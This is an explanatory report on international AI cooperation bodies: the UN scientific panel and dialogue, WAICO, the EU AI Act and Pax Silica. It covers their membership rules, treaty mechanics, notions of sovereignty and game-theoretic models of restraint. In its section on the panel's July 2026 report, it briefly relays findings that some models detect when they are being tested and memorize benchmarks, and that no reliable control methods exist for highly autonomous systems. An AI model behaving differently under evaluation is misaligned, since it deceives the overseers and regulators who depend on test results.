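# International institutions for AI cooperation: membership, purpose and the treatment of sovereignty

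## What an international AI institution is and what sovereignty means

International AI institutions are the meetings, agreements and organizations through which governments work together on artificial intelligence (AI). *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier inventory of more than a hundred. Scholars of international relations call such a group a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions that deal with one subject and have no hierarchy among them.

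Two events in July 2026 show how much international AI institutions differ. On 6 July, the United Nations (UN) opened a dialogue on AI governance in Geneva and invited all 193 of its member states. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), it was the first international AI forum to give all of them a seat. Ten days later, in Shanghai, 29 states signed an agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a separate body that China had proposed a year earlier. Governments could take part in both. Kazakhstan, for example, had a seat in Geneva and signed the agreement in Shanghai. Three weeks before signing, it had also joined Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on technology supply chains.

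### Frontier AI, compute and evaluation

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out that governments have not settled on one wording. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, cover models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

That line moves with every major release, so some rules instead set a threshold for compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) of training compute, and presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses systemic risk. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) adopts the same threshold as one of its tests for "frontier". *Frontier AI Safety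 and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold. A fixed threshold is easy to apply but goes out of date. Defining the frontier by capability avoids that problem, but someone has to test the models to find out which ones the definition covers.

Such testing, called evaluation, measures what a model can do and how it behaves, preferably before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the methods as nascent, which matters for any institution that hopes to base rules on them.

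### Declarations, treaties, forums and organizations

People use "institution" for four quite different things, and a good deal of confusion follows.

A declaration is a text in which governments state common aims. Governments often choose the word deliberately to signal that they intend no binding obligations, as the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains. The Pax Silica declaration of December 2025, for example, is nonbinding. But some declarations are treaties, such as Britain and China's 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, so whether a declaration is binding depends on what the parties intended.

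A treaty is a written agreement in which states or international organizations intend to create legal rights and duties under international law. It may also be called a convention, charter, protocol or agreement, and it does not require staff or a building. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the European Union (EU), produced a treaty on AI called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence.

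A forum is a meeting, usually recurring, with an agenda and chairs but no power over the states that attend. The Geneva dialogue is a forum. Tanner and colleagues note that its current mandate provides for only one more session, due in New York in May 2027.

An organization continues to exist between meetings, with a secretariat (a permanent staff), members, money and a procedure for making decisions. It is easy to confuse an organization with a treaty because a treaty usually creates it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as "an independent intergovernmental international organization" with headquarters in Shanghai.

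Guey and colleagues tried to measure this by scoring fifteen AI institutions and instruments out of five. An institution gets a point for each of these that it has: voting rules, a budget, a secretariat, a defined membership and a public charter. The Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020, scored four out of five, and WAICO scored one. WAICO's score dates from June 2026, a month before the signing, and is already out of date because WAICO now has a founding agreement and, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, a secretariat in Shanghai.

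The EU AI Act received full marks on the scale for the apparatus that applies it, although the Act is a law and has no members, an oddity that Guey and colleagues acknowledge. The scale also doesn't measure power, so a body could score five and still be unable to tell any member what to do.

### Signature, ratification and entry into force

When a treaty requires ratification, a state that signs it is not yet bound by its terms. Signing authenticates the text and shows that the government is willing to continue the treaty-making process. It also creates a modest duty to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

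A state that ratifies a treaty consents to be bound by it. The period between signing and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that did not sign can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Some treaties also let a state join with reservations, which exclude particular provisions.

A treaty enters into force when it starts to bind the states that have consented to it. Treaties among many states commonly require a minimum number of ratifications first. The Council of Europe's AI treaty requires five, including at least three from the Council's member states, followed by a three-month wait, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21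 signatures, the latest from June 2026, and one ratification, by the EU. The treaty was therefore still not in force nearly two years after it opened for signature.

WAICO had 38 "founding members" by November 2026, when China became the first of them to ratify the agreement, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The Chinese foreign ministry had already called the states that signed in July founding members. The figure therefore counts governments that have shown support, not states that the agreement binds.

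### Who may join

A multilateral body is open in principle to all states, or to all states in a region. A plurilateral body is limited to some states, chosen by invitation, shared values, capability or interest. The distinction depends on who can join, not on how many have joined. WAICO has 38 members and Pax Silica's declaration had 25 signatories in the summer of 2026, both far fewer than the UN's 193 members. But China presents WAICO as open to any state, while Pax Silica brings together partners around particular supply chains.

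The condition a state must meet is the entry rule. Most of the rules in use for AI are of these kinds:

- Statehood alone. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, works this way, and so does the Geneva dialogue.
- Region, as with the African Union's AI strategy.
- Shared values. The Global Partnership on AI defined itself around human rights and the democratic values its members hold in common.
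- Technical or economic capability. Guey and colleagues put the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy economies, under this heading.
- Invitation or common interest, as with the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, or Pax Silica.

Real bodies mix these. Guey and colleagues class the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government bodies that test AI models, as a group that screens for values. They could just as easily have said it screens for capability, since a government with no testing institute has little to contribute. Their coding of WAICO also deserves some caution, because they relied on Chinese founding statements from before the agreement was available, and the actual admission procedure may be less open than those statements suggest.

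### Three meanings of sovereignty

Governments of every political colour say they want to protect their sovereignty in AI, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) borrows four senses of the word from international relations theory and observes that states have used them in self-interested and often conflicting ways. Three meanings are the most useful for comparing AI institutions.

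Legal sovereignty means that a state is bound only by rules it has accepted. The whole procedure of signature and ratification rests on it.

Non-interference is the broader claim that other states may not judge or steer a state's domestic system. A government can freely ratify a human-rights treaty, which leaves its legal sovereignty intact, and later reject foreign criticism of its courts as interference.

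Digital sovereignty is a state's control over the data, infrastructure and models it depends on. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes degrees of sovereignty, from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign providers, across data, compute, models and norms. Few states can come close to full domestic control of compute. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN scientific panel's finding that the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

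China also uses the phrase "digital sovereignty" for something close to non-interference. In its position paper of 23 July 2026, written for a UN meeting on digital security, China asks countries to respect one another's digital sovereignty and asserts their right to choose their own paths of technological development. According to The Next Web, European governments mostly use the phrase to mean control over infrastructure and data. Chinese and European diplomats could therefore agree on a sentence about digital sovereignty but understand it differently.

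A policy that protects sovereignty in one of these senses can reduce it in another. A government that signs no AI treaty keeps its legal sovereignty, but if it runs its hospitals and tax office on models from a single American company, its digital sovereignty is poor because Washington can cut off the supply. The risk is real. Tanner and colleagues cite a July 2026 article by Kerry on the Trump administration's embargo on the latest models from Anthropic, an American developer. Kerry thought the embargo was wrecking the administration's own hopes of exporting American AI.

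Non-interference can also leave a state dependent on others. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 asks states to respect other countries' national sovereignty when they supply AI products and services abroad. A government that buys a data centre on these terms faces no demands about its press or elections, but it still relies on a foreign supplier for chips, repairs and updates. This reliance is weaker where the models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download them, because no supplier can recall a downloaded copy, but the government still needs the supplier's hardware.

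Owning the machines does not make a state fully sovereign over AI either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on who gets to define terms such as "high-risk AI", points out that a state can bring its data home and still regulate by a definition of risk written abroad. Such a state keeps its legal sovereignty, since nobody forced the definition on it, but it has not set its own categories.

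### The EU AI Act as pooled sovereignty

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the clearest case of the opposite trade, in which states give up some legal independence and gain some control over technology. The EU's 27 member states have pooled their sovereignty. They accept common rules and enforcement, and in return each has a say in decisions that apply to all of them.

In the EU's founding treaties, the member states gave common institutions the power to make law for a single market. The European Parliament and a council of national ministers adopt these laws together, and the ministers can act by weighted majority, so a law binds even a government that voted against it. The AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state without national ratification. National authorities enforce much of it, while the European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose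 models. The EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the text means.

Giving an international body the power to decide, interpret or check something on its members' behalf is usually called delegation. Most AI institutions involve little or no delegation, but the AI Act involves all three kinds.

In 2026, the EU adopted its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months across the whole Union. That year the EU also ratified the Council of Europe's AI treaty as a single party. The Dutch Treaty Database shows no separate signature from any EU member state, and it records the EU's declaration that it will apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act.

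In return, the member states mainly gain influence over AI companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that have signed the code of practice under the Act, and signatories commit to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Estonia or Portugal probably could not obtain that commitment alone. But the gain in digital sovereignty is partial, because a rule about who may sell in Europe does not produce European chips or models. The Act also excludes military and national-security uses, which suggests that governments are unwilling to pool sovereignty in those areas.

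Defenders and critics of pooling disagree about whether it reduces legal sovereignty. Defenders say that every member joined by choice and may leave, as Britain left the European Union in 2020. Critics say that a state which consented to a founding treaty decades ago did not consent to each law that a majority has passed since. Both descriptions are accurate. The two sides disagree about whether consenting once to a procedure counts as consenting to whatever it produces.

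### Six questions to ask of any body

Six questions are enough to describe any of these institutions, from a two-day summit to the AI Act.

1. Who may join? Look for the entry rule, and for who judges whether an applicant meets it.
2. What is it for? The main orientations are frontier risk, rights, technical standards, development and supply chains. A body may list all of them in its preamble and spend its budget on one.
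3. Who decides? Consensus gives every member a veto. Under majority voting a member can lose. A host government that pays for the secretariat may have influence that appears in no voting rule.
4. What binds? The answer may be nothing, or a treaty once it is in force, or a law that applies directly.
5. Who checks? Verification means that others check whether a state or company does what it promised. Many arrangements rely on members' reports about themselves.
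6. How does a member leave? A state can walk away from a forum by staying at home. Treaties commonly require formal notice. No EU government can leave the AI Act without leaving the Union.

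## Why states cooperate, and how that shapes membership

Some international bodies admit every state and others admit a dozen. Researchers usually explain the difference by the problem the members want to solve. States that want a common technical standard gain from every extra country that adopts it. But when states agree to forgo something profitable, they have to watch for cheating, and each new member is one more government to watch. Four theories develop this idea. They were written about trade, energy, seeds and swimming pools, so applying them to AI takes some care.

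### Rational design

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, assume that states build institutions deliberately, to serve their own goals. If so, the design of an institution should depend on the problem its members face. They describe that problem by how tempted members are to cheat, how much members disagree over dividing the gains, how many states matter, and what states do not know about one another or the world. From this they draw sixteen conjectures, three of which concern membership.

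Membership becomes more restrictive as the temptation to cheat grows. A small group is easier to hold together, and if only members enjoy the benefits, outsiders have a reason to accept the terms of entry. Punishment is also clumsy in large groups. Even among three partners, if one breaks a treaty, the other two may have to suspend their own cooperation to punish it.

They also argue that membership becomes more restrictive when states are unsure of one another's intentions. Demanding entry requirements then work as a test, because a government that plans to break the rules will not want to meet them. NATO, for instance, expects candidates to meet political conditions and bring their armed forces up to an agreed level. If joining is easy, the other members learn nothing about a candidate's intentions from its decision to join, which is a reason to doubt how much they can learn from a signature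 under a list of shared AI values.

When states mainly disagree over who gains more, an institution should admit more members. Two rivals may refuse a deal because each fears the other will benefit more. Among thirty states, a small lead for one of them matters less, and more trades are possible.

The main objection comes from the project's own evidence. Other scholars tested the conjectures in eight case studies, and Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal reported the results in a closing article, *Rational Design* (2001). Nearly 70% of the findings were strongly positive, but the conjecture that ties restrictive membership to cheating failed in all three cases that addressed it. States rarely expel one another, and excluding a state can defeat an agreement's purpose. If German factories dump chemicals into a river and the Dutch suffer downstream, an agreement without Germany is useless. An agreement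 to restrain frontier AI would also be useless if it left out a country able to build the most capable models.

### Clubs and public goods

Economists call a good public when one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and nobody can be excluded. A stable climate is the usual example. Public goods invite free-riding, which means benefiting without contributing. *A New Solution*, an essay on climate policy, traces the problem to what amounts to legal sovereignty, which lets any state stay outside a treaty and still benefit.

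Members can keep outsiders from using a club good. *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (Buchanan, 1965) uses the example of a shared swimming pool to work out how many members such a club should have. Each new member lowers everyone's share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded. The club is at its best size when the added crowding from one more member would just offset the savings in dues.

Suppose some governments share a computing cluster that costs 100 a year to run, and each member adds waiting time that costs every member 1 a year. With N members, each pays 100/N in dues and loses N to waiting.

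- With 5 members, each bears 20 + 5 = 25.
- With 10 members, each bears 10 + 10 = 20.
- With 20 members, each bears 5 + 20 = 25.

The best size is ten members. If sharing caused no waiting, every new paying member would make the rest better off, and the club should keep growing. Buchanan concludes that for a purely public good, even a club of everyone is too small. So the theory predicts limited entry for goods like computing time and open entry for goods like published safety research, which any number of countries can read at once.

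However, open entry does not make states contribute. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) modelled climate agreements and found that without penalties on outsiders, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little, but small trade penalties on non-participants could hold a large coalition together. The nearest equivalent in AI would probably be to withhold chips or market access from states that stay out.

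The most important weakness of Buchanan's theory here, which he pointed out himself, is that it applies only where members join for economic reasons, not for "camaraderie". Guey and colleagues describe membership of the Global Partnership on AI as, in effect, a declaration of political kinship. If they are right, dues and crowding explain little about who belongs to it.

### Regime complexes

Rational design and club theory both look at one body at a time. Raustiala and Victor (2004), in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, studied what happens when several bodies already deal with the same subject. Their case was the control of seeds, plant extracts and plant genes, which fell under five overlapping sets of international rules.

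In such a setting, governments choose the forum that suits them. Developing countries had strong influence in the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which is open to all states, and in 1983 it declared plant genetic resources the common heritage of mankind. The United States preferred the trade talks that led to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Joining the WTO required concessions, but developing countries wanted the market access that came with membership, so the United States could demand stronger patent rules in return. The theory therefore predicts that open and restricted bodies will exist side by side, and that each state will favour the one where it has most influence.

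Membership alone did not determine an institution's rules, though. The UN's biodiversity convention and the WTO had broadly the same members, yet their rules on plant genes conflicted. Environment ministries dominated the convention, while trade ministries dominated the WTO. Governments sometimes wrote conflicting rules on purpose, to force a change in the other forum.

All this rests on a single case, which Raustiala and Victor call unusually intricate. The case concerns commercial property, and states may behave differently where they fear for their security. Scholars still disagree about whether one body would govern AI better than several overlapping ones.

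### Rival institutions

Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, describe how such collections of institutions grow. A group of states dislikes what an existing institution does and cannot change it from inside. If the group has an alternative, the institution will normally make concessions. It may fail to do so because its leaders doubt that the group will use the alternative, or because some members block the change. The dissatisfied states may then shift their efforts to another existing body or create a new one. Morse and Keohane call the second option competitive regime creation.

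The founders of a rival body want it to do what the old one would not, so they may admit only like-minded states, at least at first. In 2002 a Spanish warship stopped a North Korean vessel carrying missiles, but nobody had a legal right to confiscate them, and the vessel sailed on after two days. The United States and ten partners responded in 2003 with the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal arrangement for intercepting weapons shipments. It had more than 100 participants by late 2012, though China, India, Brazil and South Africa had still not joined.

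The International Renewable Energy Agency was open to a much wider group of states from the start. Germany thought the existing International Energy Agency was too attached to fossil fuels, and 75 states signed up at the new agency's founding conference in 2009. Guey and colleagues see WAICO as a rival institution of this general kind.

Morse and Keohane concede that they offer no explanatory theory and have not systematically tested their propositions. This is a clear problem for explaining membership, because they accept that founders can secure control through a narrow membership, favourable voting rules or a mandate that suits them, and almost any entry rule is consistent with one of these.

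### A standards game

A numerical example makes the theories easier to compare. Suppose two countries each have to choose a format for reporting safety tests of AI models. If they choose the same one, developers can write a single report for both markets. Country 1 already uses format X and Country 2 uses format Y. In each cell of the table, the first number is Country 1's gain and the second is Country 2's.

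| | Country 2 uses X | Country 2 uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 uses X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Country 1 uses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose the two countries settle on X. Country 2 would have preferred Y, but if it switches to Y alone, its gain falls from 2 to 0. Neither country has a reason to break the agreement, so there is no need for inspections. Koremenos and colleagues use technical standards as their example of cooperation with no enforcement problem, and expect membership to be inclusive because everyone benefits when more countries take part.

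The countries can still argue about which format to adopt, since the choice decides who gets 3 and who gets 2. The country that gets 2 may try to reopen the question later. A standards body therefore needs a fair procedure and a place to meet, but has little need to inspect its members' laboratories.

The word "standard" can mislead, because whether an agreement enforces itself depends on what a party would gain by cheating, not on what the agreement is called. A rule that developers must run expensive safety tests is also called a standard, but a company can publicly claim to follow the rule and still skip the tests.

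### A restraint game

Suppose two countries promise not to train models above some level of capability until they have better safety tests. Each can keep the promise or race ahead.

| | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Country 1 races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Country 1 does better by racing whatever Country 2 does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if Country 2 shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if Country 2 races. Country 2 faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had shown restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

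A promise alone changes none of these numbers, but the risk of being caught does. Let p be the probability that the other side detects cheating and L the loss that a detected cheat suffers. Cheating on a restrained partner is then worth 4 − pL on average, and keeping the promise is worth 3. Compliance pays when

3 ≥ 4 − pL, which means pL ≥ 1.

The chance of detection must be at least 0.5 if L is 2, and at least 0.25 if L is 4. If L is 0.5, even certain detection will not deter cheating.

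False alarms make the requirement stricter. Suppose a country that keeps its promise still faces a 10% chance of being wrongly accused, with the same loss of 2. Keeping the promise is then worth only 2.8, so the chance of catching a real cheat has to rise to 60%. Koremenos and colleagues argue that a central body can help because it can judge whether an apparent breach was deliberate or excusable. They expect states to centralize more when they are unsure what others are doing and when the temptation to cheat is strong.

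The condition makes it worthwhile for each country to keep restraining itself once both are doing so, but it doesn't lead them to start. If one country is already racing and nobody enforces the agreement, the other gets 0 for restraint and 1 for racing.

Governments cannot easily substitute a very large penalty, L, for checking, because other states have to impose it, usually at some loss to themselves, and a great power can retaliate. The alternative is to raise p, the chance of detection, which requires that foreigners be able to learn what a country's largest data centres are doing. Proposals for an AI inspectorate try to arrange this. A state that accepts inspection by treaty keeps its legal sovereignty but gives up some of its claim to non-interference, and it may worry that inspectors will carry away commercial or military secrets.

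An agreement meant to restrain AI development has to include the states that are able to race, whatever their political systems, and it gains little from including others. The United States and China hold most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a treaty between them would cover most of the problem for now. A treaty among fifty democracies would not do so without China.

Most existing bodies do not choose their members that way. Among the fifteen cases that Guey and colleagues coded, the bodies that screen for shared values are also the ones that lean towards rights and safety. Uncertainty about other states' intentions, or political kinship, explains this pattern better than the link between cheating and small membership. None of the four bodies that the researchers class as values-gated asks a government to forgo a more capable model, so members have little to cheat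 on.

### Sharing access to AI

Many governments have no frontier model to restrain and little influence over standards. They want computing power, models and trained people, all of which someone has to pay for.

The shared cluster shows why that is hard. Five governments that fund it together each bear 25, made up of 20 in dues and 5 in waiting. If they admit five more that cannot pay, the dues stay the same but the waiting doubles, so each founder bears 30. The newcomers gain a great deal, but open membership will not last unless the founders get something in return.

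States that fund an institution may ask for control over it. Koremenos and colleagues expect states that contribute more to demand more say, citing the International Monetary Fund, where larger economies supply more of the capital and have more of the votes. Recipients would prefer one vote each. A founder may also fund an institution to gain influence or future customers, which is easier to arrange but leaves recipients dependent on its goodwill. Shortly before states signed WAICO's founding agreement, Guey and colleagues noted that it was still undefined who would pay for the organization and who would make its decisions.

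States could also accept restrictions in exchange for access to technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons, which gave countries without a weapons programme a reason to join. An AI treaty could make a similar offer with computing power. It would then need to check the recipients as well, because a computing cluster that runs hospital software could also be used for work the treaty prohibits.

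One country can download an open-weight model without leaving less for others, so the theory of clubs implies that everyone should be let in. Someone still has to pay to train the model. At present that is usually a company or its investors, who can stop releasing the weights of new models whenever they like.

### Where AI departs from the models

Nobody knows the real payoffs. The 4 for cheating is based on the assumption that racing ahead alone is worthwhile. A government that thinks an unsafe model would endanger its own people might put the figure at 2. It would then prefer mutual restraint, which is worth 3, and no penalty for cheating would be needed as long as each side trusted the other to hold back. Two governments may also hold different beliefs about the same technology, so that only one of them sees a prisoners' dilemma.

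Koremenos and colleagues expect states in this position to pool their research and to keep their agreements flexible. The conjecture on flexibility held up in all five case studies that addressed it. Their example is the Antarctic Treaty, which its parties could change only by unanimous consent for the first thirty years. The parties used that time to learn how the treaty worked, and the parties to an AI agreement would have to learn much faster.

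The restraint game above also has only one round, but governments deal with each other year after year, so losing future cooperation is itself a penalty for cheating. If a country cheats this year and faces mutual racing next year, it gets 1 next year instead of 3, a loss of 2. If cooperation never recovers, and each year counts for 80% as much as the year before, the total loss is 8. A one-in-eight chance of detection would then be enough to deter cheating.

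But if each year counts for only 20% as much as the one before, the total loss is 0.5 and no amount of detection is enough. A government that expects AI to give someone a decisive lead within a year or two is close to this case. Koremenos and colleagues similarly argue that in arms control, when a first strike could paralyse an opponent, the enforcement problem overwhelms everything else.

Finally, the players in these games are states, but private companies build most frontier models. Companies can break a promise that their government meant to keep, and they can also shape what governments want. In the 1980s, as Morse and Keohane recount, American firms persuaded the US government to seek stronger patent protection, and rich countries then moved the negotiations from the UN's intellectual property agency to the trade talks, where they had more leverage.

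A treaty can make each state answer for its own firms, as the OECD's anti-bribery convention of 1998 does. National laws forbid the bribes and national courts punish them, while a central inspection system checks that governments are policing their companies. Inspectors under a similar AI treaty would spend more time checking national regulators than visiting data centres. That is easier for a government to accept, but it works only if the regulators can see what the companies are doing. A government that wants its own companies to win has little reason to scrutinise them closely.

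## The United Nations dialogue and scientific panel

Club theory predicts open entry for bodies much like the UN's two on AI. A scientific panel writes reports for all governments, and a yearly dialogue lets them all discuss the reports. Taking part requires very little of a state, and neither body can tell a state what to do.

### From UNESCO's Recommendation to the Global Digital Compact

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence was an earlier attempt at a text for all countries. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted it in November 2021 and based it on human rights and human dignity. In it, they ask governments to assess the ethical impact of AI systems, and they oppose the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. States with very different surveillance practices accepted that passage, which was probably easier because a UNESCO recommendation is not a treaty.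 Members do not ratify it and only report on how they have applied it. The United States, which left UNESCO in 2018 and rejoined in 2023, had no part in the decision.

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In the Compact, governments decided to set up a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on AI governance, but left the details to later negotiations, which Spain and Costa Rica led in New York over several months.

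One dispute was over how much influence governments should have over the panel. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating its members. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, but they could not agree on detailed operating rules and settled for a vague text.

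### Resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote on 26 August 2025. The four-page text is usually known by its number, 79/325.

The panel's job is to summarize existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may add shorter briefs on particular subjects. It does no experiments and has no power to conduct inspections.

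The dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments and other participants are to discuss cooperation and share what they have learned. The resolution lists seven subjects, including safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, open-source models and the gap in computing capacity between rich and poor countries. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards, which the participants do not negotiate.

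Both bodies may address only non-military AI, a limit that became stricter during the negotiations. In the UN General Assembly's second draft, from June 2025, the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Compact. In the third draft, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. In the fourth draft, from July, the activities of the panel and the dialogue were "limited to" non-military AI, and the final text kept that wording.

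The panel's first report keeps to the limit, leaving out military applications, autonomous weapons, and military chemical and biological misuse. This is a large omission, because a model that can find flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's software. The limit does not apply to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who called again for controls on autonomous weapons at the opening of the Geneva dialogue, as Tanner and colleagues report.

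The resolution does not use the word "sovereignty". The word was hardly necessary, because a summary or a scientific report cannot bind a state and so does not threaten its legal sovereignty. Non-interference is less protected, since the panel may describe what AI is doing inside a country even if its government objects, and human rights are on the dialogue's agenda. For digital sovereignty, the resolution offers poorer countries help with computing capacity and skills, but no money. UN staff must support both bodies "within existing resources", and anything further depends on voluntary contributions.

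### Choosing the panel

The Secretary-General ran an open call for candidates and recommended 40 for the General Assembly to appoint. Members serve for three years in their personal capacity, and the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* describes the posts as unpaid. The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation and bars UN employees. It also calls for a balance of regions and sexes, and for "due consideration" of governments' nominees, which was the most that developing countries obtained on nominations.

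More than 2,600 people applied. The 40 members chosen come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

The UN General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Newsday reported that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour.

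According to the United Nations' press summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US representative objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

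The panel cannot regulate anything, so the objection makes little sense as a defence of legal sovereignty. It is easier to explain as a choice of forum, of the kind Raustiala and Victor describe, because the General Assembly gives every country one vote. However, the United States had let the resolution pass without a vote six months earlier.

Ukraine's narrower reason was its "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative supported the panel but cited the expert's links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The press summary gives no reason for Paraguay's or Tunisia's position.

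Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote and asked for "comprehensive international frameworks" in which developing countries have a fair part. China's own representative wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain's representative asked the panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

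### The July 2026 report

The panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half. The first full report is due in 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Models have memorized the answers to some published tests, and some can detect when they are being tested. Government experts mostly see the testing data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

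This creates what the panel calls an evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late. The panel reports that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured.

The panel is equally concerned with who makes decisions about AI. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. American institutions produced 59 of those models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. The panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly developing, that take no part in major discussions of AI governance. It argues that a country can have access to AI without having any influence over how the technology works. For example, in Tigrinya, a language that 7 to 9 million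 people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

The panel declined to draw a conclusion on some questions, such as how AI affects employment. One study found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by roughly 15%, in relative terms, in the occupations most exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

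Reporters at the launch asked what governments should do. One asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before their release, according to the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicize the panel's work and make it less able to present the evidence. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions can be used in Washington, Beijing and Manila. The resolution had already ruled out prescriptions.

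In places the panel comes close to making recommendations anyway, including two that would enlarge the UN's own role. It calls a UN-based platform for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", and it suggests that the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI "may help" poorer countries.

### Is the panel independent?

A week after the report's release, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argued that outsiders could not tell how independent the panel was. The panel's report names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It does not state the amounts or conditions of the donations, or include declarations of members' interests. The resolution requires candidates to disclose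 conflicts of interest when nominated, and members to keep doing so, but it does not require anyone to publish these disclosures.

Tucker and colleagues also objected to how the panel handles evidence and disagreement. The panel criticizes developers for evaluating their own systems, but many of its own figures on what AI can do come from developers or people close to them. It is supposed to record scientific disagreement, yet it presents a broad consensus. Ressa described the contents as the minimum on which all 40 members agree, but according to the report's disclaimer, no member is expected to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell which points the members disputed.

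None of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel, as Tucker and colleagues acknowledge. Dignum had a stake in the subject too, having served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

Oweke points to two further weaknesses. The first is that four of the panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. The second is that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy agenda, now coordinates the panel's secretariat, with help from staff at several other agencies. Governments had not wanted the Office to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on a wider group of UN agencies.

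The report itself contains part of the panel's defence. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content, and the panel says it had full discretion over what went in. These promises and reporting lines don't meet the request for published declarations. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged close ties between the panel and donors who had financed AI companies the panel assessed, and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties don't show that anyone changed a finding, and the July report is not favourable to the companies. But critics had wanted the panel to disclose ties of this kind itself.

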